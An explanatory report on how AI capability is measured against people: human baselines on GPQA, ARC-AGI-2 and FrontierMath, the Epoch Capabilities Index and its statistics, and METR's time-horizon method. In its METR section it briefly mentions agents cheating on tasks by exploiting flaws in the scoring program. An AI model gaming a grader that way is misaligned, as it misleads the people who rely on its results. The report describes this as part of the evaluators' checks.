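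The expert baseline on GPQA is 65%, or 74% after leaving out mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to estimate what careful experts could do, but models' careless mistakes still count against them. Developers also usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because the experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. This selection raises the experts' score on the subset and lowers the non-experts'. Suppose two experts each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. They will both be right on about half the questions, and their recorded score on that half will be 100%, although two new experts of equal skill would still get 70%.

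OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its o1 model outperformed them, scoring 77.3% with one attempt per question. The announcement doesn't state how many experts took part or how long they had. It cautions that o1 was not more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Later users have mixed up the baselines. The UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page, which documents a ready-made version of the test, attributes an expert score of 69.7% to the original paper, but the figure more likely comes from OpenAI's new experts, since OpenAI cites a baseline of 70%.

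These differences mattered when models scored between 65% and 77%, but they no longer affect the verdict. The testing company Vals AI lists a top score of 95.45% in September 2026 on its *GPQA Diamond* results page, or 189 of the 198 questions, far above every version of the expert baseline. The company has now archived the page because the benchmark is saturated. The top score may also be close to the ceiling, because expert reviewers for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions and marked those seven unreliable.

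### ARC-AGI-2: the average person and the panel

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large human study, in which 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. A puzzle remained a candidate only if at least two people solved at least part of it within their first two attempts.

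The study has produced several figures for human performance:

| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average on one set of evaluation puzzles (an outside estimate) | about 53% |
| All attempts, before the selection of puzzles | 62% |
| All attempts at the selected puzzles | 66% |
| The selected puzzles, averaged puzzle by puzzle | 75% |
| Selected puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

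The benchmark's leaderboard shows the 100% as the score of a "human panel", but no individual earned it. Participants attempted an average of about 33 of the 1,848 test grids each, so the panel's result combines the successes of many people. The outside estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It divides the average number of people who solved each puzzle in the set used for the leaderboard, about 4.8, by the nine or ten who tried it. The post attributes the higher average of 75% to the training puzzles, which are easier and far more numerous. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives a different average, 60%.

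The two-person rule lets in puzzles that most people can't solve. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, there is a 26% chance that at least two of them solve it and it passes. If half of people can solve it, the chance is 98%. A panel can therefore score 100% even if its members average 50% or less.

The average, though, probably understates what people could do with full effort. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a hard puzzle after a brief look counted as a failure. As the LessWrong post points out, people with a fixed 90 minutes and $5 per success earn the most by moving on quickly from hard puzzles. The right baseline for a motivated individual with plenty of time is above 53%, but we can't tell from the study how far above.

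By the post's latest update, Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 85%, which is above every average in the table but below the panel's score. This was good evidence that AI had overtaken a typical test-taker, but not enough to show that AI could solve every puzzle that people can solve.

The first version of the benchmark had a different kind of baseline. Two people took its private test and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but nothing suggests that they were typical. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that crowdworkers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 98.8% of all the public puzzles, including the easier training ones, at least one of the roughly ten crowdworkers who tried the puzzle solved it. The leaderboard lists human scores of 98% for the first version and 100% for the second, which makes the newer puzzles look slightly easier for people, although their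 makers designed them to be harder. For the third version, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people and releases the data, so others can calculate whichever baseline they need.

### FrontierMath: one team or eight

FrontierMath is a set of about 300 mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to questions that Fields Medalists find hard. In 2025, Epoch AI ran a contest at MIT to obtain a human baseline. About forty strong mathematicians, from undergraduates with excellent competition records to people with PhDs, formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. Epoch AI compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini at a medium effort setting.

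Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, with individual teams solving between 13% and 26%. o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems. The teams combined solved 35%, or eight problems, counting every problem that at least one team solved. So o4-mini was ahead of the average team by less than one problem and behind the combined teams by three. With so few problems, the safest conclusion is that o4-mini and a typical team were about equal.

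The average team score is probably too low a baseline, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields in the contest, and an organisation that needed such problems solved would assemble a better team. The pooled score is too high, because it compares eight human attempts at each problem with one by the model. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance in the contest between the two, at about 20% to 30%. A fair pooled comparison would also pool many runs of the model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later did this for a large collection of runs, including 32 by GPT-5, and estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 70%.

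The contest's rules also affected the comparison. A team had about 50 person-minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey said they had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone. More time might have raised the human score considerably. The model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Hard problems counted double, and each field with a correct answer earned a bonus point, so solving as many problems as possible was not always the best way to win. The organisers also chose problems that suited the participants' knowledge, because they wanted to compare reasoning. On the full benchmark, which covers many more fields, the model's broad knowledge would give it a greater advantage.

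Extending the result to the whole benchmark is harder still. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the results for this difference, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the contest problems were probably easier than others in the same difficulty tier. If the method overstates human scores by the same factor, the human range falls to about 15–27%.

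In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on the benchmark's first three tiers, well above an average team's score on any calculation. Whether it also beats the pooled score of eight teams depends on whether that score is nearer 52% or 27%, and we can't tell which from the contest.

### Two proposals for a common human scale

A baseline tied to one benchmark stops being useful once models saturate the benchmark and testers move to a harder one. Two proposals from 2026 would instead measure AI against people in general.

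*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for Google DeepMind and others to judge how close AI is to matching the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same private tasks, many for each faculty, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the US). The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty.

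The proposal would prevent testers from choosing a flattering comparison group, and a profile would expose a weakness that an overall average hides. It also requires uncertainty estimates, which many baselines lack. But a sample of the general population contains few specialists. In a sample of 1,000 adults, the 99th percentile depends on ten people, who may not include a heart surgeon. On specialist tests like GPQA, most of the sample would be guessing, so a high percentile would mean little. The sample also can't represent humanity as a whole, because it leaves out adults without an upper secondary education.

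Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample. This standard is much stricter than "as good as the average person", because few people would meet it themselves. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still well below half.

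Equal access to tools is also difficult to arrange. If an AI system can search the web during a memory test, the test no longer measures memory. Giving people web access too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues say that testers will have to settle such issues test by test. They also insist that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the actual work.

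Romero and colleagues try to avoid testing new people at all. They start from questions with known human success rates, taken from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as attention, knowledge and quantitative reasoning. Language models then estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, given the success rate and background of the people who actually took the test. The estimated share *p* becomes a difficulty level *L*:

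*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten would succeed at level 1 and one in 1,000 at level 3. The scale is meant to make success at a given level equally rare among people in every dimension. Researchers could then compare the difficulty of any benchmark whose questions have such ratings with human ability, even if nobody had tested people on it.

The original rating scales needed very different bases. For knowledge, the fitted base was about 5, so about one person in 130 would succeed at level 3. For volume, roughly the amount of material in a task, it was about 32, so only about one person in 33,000 would. For comprehension, it was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. A model at level 3 in all three dimensions would therefore compare very differently with people in each, but an uncalibrated chart would show the three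 as equal.

The scale's reliability depends on how accurate the language models' estimates are. To check them, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the rate among all participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's own rate unadjusted. On TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

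Extrapolating from test-takers to the whole world is a larger step than any of these checks covers, and no one has tested a representative sample of the world's population to confirm it. The estimates are also weak at the hardest levels, which matter most for advanced AI, because school tests contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer. For now, the DeepMind proposal would measure a narrower population directly at a high cost, while the calibrated scales give cheap estimates for everyone that may be badly wrong for some groups and subjects.

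### Is human performance the wrong yardstick?

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) objects to treating human performance as the target to beat. It accepts that this has helped AI advance quickly, but argues that a focus on replacing people has serious limits and dangers. The objection is persuasive because people and AI systems are good at different things. A model may know more chemistry than any chemist and still misread an instruction that a new assistant would follow. An average score that puts the model "at human level" describes neither ability, and doesn't measure how well a chemist would do with the model's help.

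Combining people and AI can give more accurate answers than either alone, but the gain may be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was ahead of people by 19 percentage points on average. All three ways of combining them were more accurate than either alone on 122 low-confidence questions, but across the full set of 952 questions the best combinations beat AI alone by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. An organisation would have to decide whether the gain was worth the cost of the people.

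Human baselines are still necessary when the goal is for AI to assist people. To show that the combination helps, researchers must know how well the person does alone, which is the human baseline, and how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance was which of the two did better alone. People with AI did much better than people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

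The objection does show that parity with people shouldn't be treated as the threshold, and the mammogram studies also count against treating it that way. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, a project that places groups of people on a capability index, warns that a model at its "domain expert" level can't necessarily replace experts in their actual work.

In a few uses, the goal is for a model to resemble people, such as when a company wants to predict how customers will react to a product. Scoring higher than the average person is then irrelevant. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, criticise benchmarks of human-like ability for using answers that people have not validated and for ignoring how much people's responses vary. If 60% of people answer a question one way and 40% the other, a model that always gives the majority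 answer would get full marks on an ordinary test but would imitate the population poorly.

The choice of people also matters in studies of AI assistance. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so an employer who relies on experiments with crowdworkers may underestimate how much the same system would help trained staff.

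## Estimating capability from a mostly empty table of scores

A human baseline applies to only one benchmark, and two models often have no benchmark in common. One table from Epoch AI had a row for each of 179 models and a column for each of 38 benchmarks. It held only 1,324 scores, so about four in five cells were empty. A forecaster who wants to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 will often have no shared benchmark to use, because nobody ran the old model on new tests where it would have scored near zero, or the new model on old tests where it would have scored near 100%.

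Averaging the available scores favours models that took only easy tests. We can correct for this if one model took both an easy test and a hard one, because we can use its two scores to estimate how much harder the second test is. We can then compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard one. Examiners compare pupils who sat different papers in much the same way. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together.

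### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their equation predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

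The link function *σ* is an assumed S-shaped curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Values of 1, 2 and 3 for *α*(*C* − *D*) give expected scores of 73%, 88% and 95%. The curve is symmetrical, so −1, −2 and −3 give 27%, 12% and 5%.

Fitting the equation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because they would have linked the benchmarks only weakly. The fit uses no release dates or data on computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

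Scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore arbitrarily set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 means nothing by itself, but we can compare its distance from GPT-4, at 1.60, with the distance between two other models.

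### Three models and two tests

In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, model P took an easy test, model R took a hard one, and model Q took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | no score | 73% |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| R | no score | 50% | 50% |

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and assume for now that the hard test's slope is also 1.

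1. P's 73% on the easy test corresponds to a gap of 1, so P's capability is 1.
2. Q's 88% on the same test corresponds to a gap of 2, so Q's capability is 2.
3. Q's 27% on the hard test corresponds to a gap of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
4. R's 50% on the hard test corresponds to a gap of 0, so R's capability is 3.

R is two units ahead of P, although they never took the same test and R has the lowest average in the table. The equation also fills the empty cells by predicting that P would score 12% on the hard test and R would score 95% on the easy one.

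R's two-unit lead depends on the assumption that the hard test's slope is 1. If the slope were 2, the test's difficulty would be 2.5 and R would lead by 1.5 units. If the slope were 0.5, the difficulty would be 4 and R would lead by 3 units. All three versions fit the four scores perfectly. Scores from a fourth model that took both tests would determine the slope. If it scored 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, only a slope of 1 would fit.

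The comparison also depends entirely on Q. If Q had seen some of the hard test's answers in training and scored 38% instead of 27%, the hard test would look easier, and R's estimated capability would fall by half a unit even though R's own score was the same. In a real table many models link most pairs of benchmarks, so one unreliable score distorts the estimates less.

### What the fitted scale showed

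Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they fitted a line with one bend, growth was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. By itself this is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the method also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

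The scale agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

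Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so sparse data from a long period make any two measures look more closely related. An *R*² of 0.85 across several years therefore doesn't show that the index can predict which of two models from the same month has the longer time horizon.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new test. Then *α*(*C* − *D*) is about −3.9, but we can't tell from the score how much of this comes from the slope *α* and how much from the distance between *C* and *D*. If the slope is 1, the test's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability, and the best models,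 improving by 0.55 units a year, would need about seven years to reach 50%. If the slope is 3, the distance is 1.3 units and they would need less than two and a half years.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability has been falling. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year. But the estimate depends on how capability rises with computing power, which they could measure in only three families of models, and plausible values range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

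### How today's index differs

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this model as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. The equation is the same, but Epoch AI sets the scale by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130 and GPT-5 as 150, instead of using one benchmark as the reference. Judging by those two models, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

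The fitting method is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI reports the average of that range and a 90% interval. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes less noise where the expected score is near 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near either end carry little information about capability.

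Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, the first version of the visual puzzle test, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of ECI scores.

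In data from September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with an interval of 158.7 to 164.4. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two models clearly. Some intervals are much wider. Qwen3-Max's runs from 140.5 to 157.8, which is about 15 months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. That rate began in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models improved by 6 points a year. The newer data support the acceleration for which Ho and colleagues' test gave only suggestive evidence.

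Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if its own scores stay the same, because the index fits all the data together. New scores can move it further. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, had an ECI of 134.9 in an early table and 140.6 in the September 2026 data, an increase equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. Forecasters comparing ECI values should therefore take them all from the same release of the index.

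### Is one number enough?

A single capability number for each system predicts most scores fairly well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79). In Ho and colleagues' fit, the equation explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

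The prediction for a particular model can still be far off. In Epoch AI's early table, three model versions have the same ECI of 138.6. But on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, o3-mini 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%.

Some of these errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the second dimension in the data "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weaker vision and mathematics. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These are more useful than the general ECI to a buyer with a specialised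 job, especially since a highly specialised model may score low on the general index.

Researchers usually use factor analysis to investigate how many abilities a set of tests measures. This method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu kept 421 configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and applied factor analysis to the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the benchmarks share. That figure rises to 90.2% when each base model gets one row instead of a separate row for each effort setting.

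Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. They did not form a factor of their own under a rule that Zhu set before the analysis. A prediction test gave more support to the idea of several abilities. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%.

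That gain is statistically clear, but it appeared only with linear learners, which add up weighted inputs. The simple average did better with tree learners, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs. The linear learners made smaller errors overall, so their result should count for more, but it is still only modest support for using several factors.

The two results are compatible, because a weak second factor can improve predictions a little without standing out from chance in a sample of 96. The gain was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a separate ability for paid work. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark partly from scores on the other three, so the test doesn't show whether a buyer could do without all four.

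### Size, age and the general factor

A dominant factor can also result from the mixture of models in the sample. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size has a similar effect on benchmark scores. Ordinary factor analysis ignores size, so the "capability" it finds may be little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Methods based on scaling laws predict performance from size, but they ignore measurement error and fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

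Kearns combines the two approaches by using a model's size to help predict its capabilities, then treating its scores as the result of those capabilities plus measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the combined method removed the dominant factor that had stood for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method did. According to Zhu, Kearns's adjustment for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

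Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the sample is too small to show that the share really fell. If it did, a general index is less useful to a buyer choosing between two models from the same month than to a forecaster following progress over several years.

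Answers to individual questions reveal more detail than average scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare six possible factor structures. The one that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A general ability thus explains much of the data, but each benchmark also measures something specific to it, which a single index treats as noise.

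Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose with model size consistently across different groups of models, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for raw scores. They caution that many leaderboard entries are small variations on the same few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are.

### Four axes, with people on them

A single capability scale fits people less well than it fits models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it placed groups of people on the Rosetta Stone scale. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of people and models can fit both tests.

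A four-axis version of the index, from September 2026, gives every model and every human group four abilities instead of one. The weights on the four abilities differ by benchmark, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The curve for each benchmark starts at that benchmark's guessing rate instead of zero.

Estimating four abilities takes much more data than estimating one, but only 6% of the cells in this table have a score, an average of about six per test-taker. Many different estimates fit such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs of the fit at first converged on two different sets of axes.

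The fit became stable only with two further assumptions:

- **An ordering of people.** A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The fit must obey this rule.
- **Progress within model families.** Each release is probably better than the one before it, and more so after a longer gap. The scores can overrule this expectation.

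With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version also predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis fit, which is good evidence that one number isn't enough to describe capability when the table includes human scores.

Four of the ten runs nevertheless placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis, while fitting the scores just as well as the other six. The difference changes the forecasts:

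| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | The best models reach skilled generalists in about September 2026 and pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027 | The best models will soon have passed every human group |
| Abstract puzzles | The best models have probably passed average people and reach domain experts by spring 2027 | The best models are still below average people |

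The six-to-four split between runs only reflects where the computer's search happened to settle, so it isn't a probability of 60% against 40%. A forecaster should therefore report both sets of dates, or a range that covers them. Measurements of people on agentic tasks would be the most useful new data, because only a handful exist.

Assuming progress within model families also pushes the estimates towards a rising trend, which the forecasts then extend. Fitting the trend mostly to models with well-estimated abilities reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it.

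### Scores that are missing for a reason

These methods work best when scores are "missing at random". In statistics, this means that once we take the known scores into account, the chance that a cell is empty doesn't depend on the score it would have held. This is roughly true when a tester skips a hard test because the model failed an easier one whose score is in the table. It isn't true when a developer withholds a score because it dislikes the result.

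Selective reporting can noticeably inflate an estimate of capability. Suppose a model's apparent capability varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points, and its developer publishes the best four of eight results. An estimate from those four will be about 3.6 points too high on average, which is three months of progress at the recent rate.

To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are high or low. Ho and colleagues also checked for the bias by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant.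 But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, too few to rule out a bias of that size.

Testers' priorities create other gaps. Epoch AI concentrates on leading models, so smaller ones have fewer scores. Old tests can lack scores for the leading models. In the four-axis index, the benchmarks that best define the question-answering axis have no scores for any model released after mid-2024. The positions of today's best models on that axis therefore come from the index's assumptions, and the apparent human lead is over old models. The forecasts sensibly leave this axis out.

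Using only complete rows, as Zhu did, avoids guessing the missing scores, but the results apply only to configurations that testers had run on every benchmark.

A common way to check a model that predicts missing scores is to hide some known scores and see how well it predicts them. This can't reveal selective reporting, because every hidden score is one that somebody chose to publish. A more useful check is to assume that the missing scores are worse than predicted, perhaps by five or ten points, and see whether the conclusion changes. If a buyer's choice between two AI systems would change, the buyer should run the missing test.

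### How much comes from the data

Ho and colleagues estimate 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each number. The estimated growth rate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. They refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, and the median rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated capabilities also changed little when they used a different benchmark to set the scale.

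The choice of period matters more. The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. Including the earlier models lowers the growth rate to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for three years ahead from about 4.5 units to 3.8, a difference of more than a year of progress at the faster rate.

The scores also can't determine the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, with an *R*² of 0.868 against 0.864. The two shapes differ most near the ends, so they can give different estimates of how far models are from a benchmark they almost always fail. The choice of shape also affects whether equal steps on the index are equal gains.

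The choice of benchmarks is another assumption. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. An index built mainly from office tasks could rank the same models differently.

For models with many scores in the middle of the range, the estimates depend mostly on the data, and a gap of ten ECI points between two such models is good evidence that one is more capable across these benchmarks. Estimates for a model with only four or five scores, or for a new benchmark that almost every model fails, depend much more on the assumed curve and slope. The estimated dates at which models pass groups of people depend most on assumptions, because equally good fits to the same scores can place those people above or below today's best models.

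## Tasks timed against people: the METR time horizon

An ECI score means little to someone who doesn't know the index. METR's time horizon expresses capability in a more familiar unit, the time that skilled people need for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

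### How METR measures it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Version 1.1 of its suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
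2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
4. A computer fits a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rates, plotted against the logarithm of the human time.
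5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one engineer finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR says using ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer. If a third engineer gives up after six hours, METR leaves that attempt out of the calculation.

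The curve in step 4 gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes people time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The computer chooses both numbers separately for each model. Suppose an invented agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate |
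|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If the curve had a steeper slope of 2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be two hours. The two horizons aren't separate measurements, because both come from the same curve, which is defined by two numbers. Better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because they make the curve flatter.

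The same curve puts this agent's 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR says measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost none broken or wrongly scored.

Many of the 228 tasks are similar to one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR calculates the error bars by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. The interval mainly shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

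### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them out, so the horizon doesn't measure how much work an agent can get through. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

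The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who has maintained a program for years might need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. An employer should therefore judge a task's length by how long a newcomer would take, because using the experienced engineer's time would lead it to overestimate what the agent can do.

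Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. An agent with a four-hour horizon on software might manage only two to six minutes on such tasks. Even within programming, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR does not explain this result in its note on the limits of its method.

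An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research.

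A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks are worth delegating. In the earlier insurance-style calculation, the AI had to succeed 88% of the time to break even. The hypothetical agent has a four-hour horizon but reaches that rate only on tasks shorter than about 33 minutes. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

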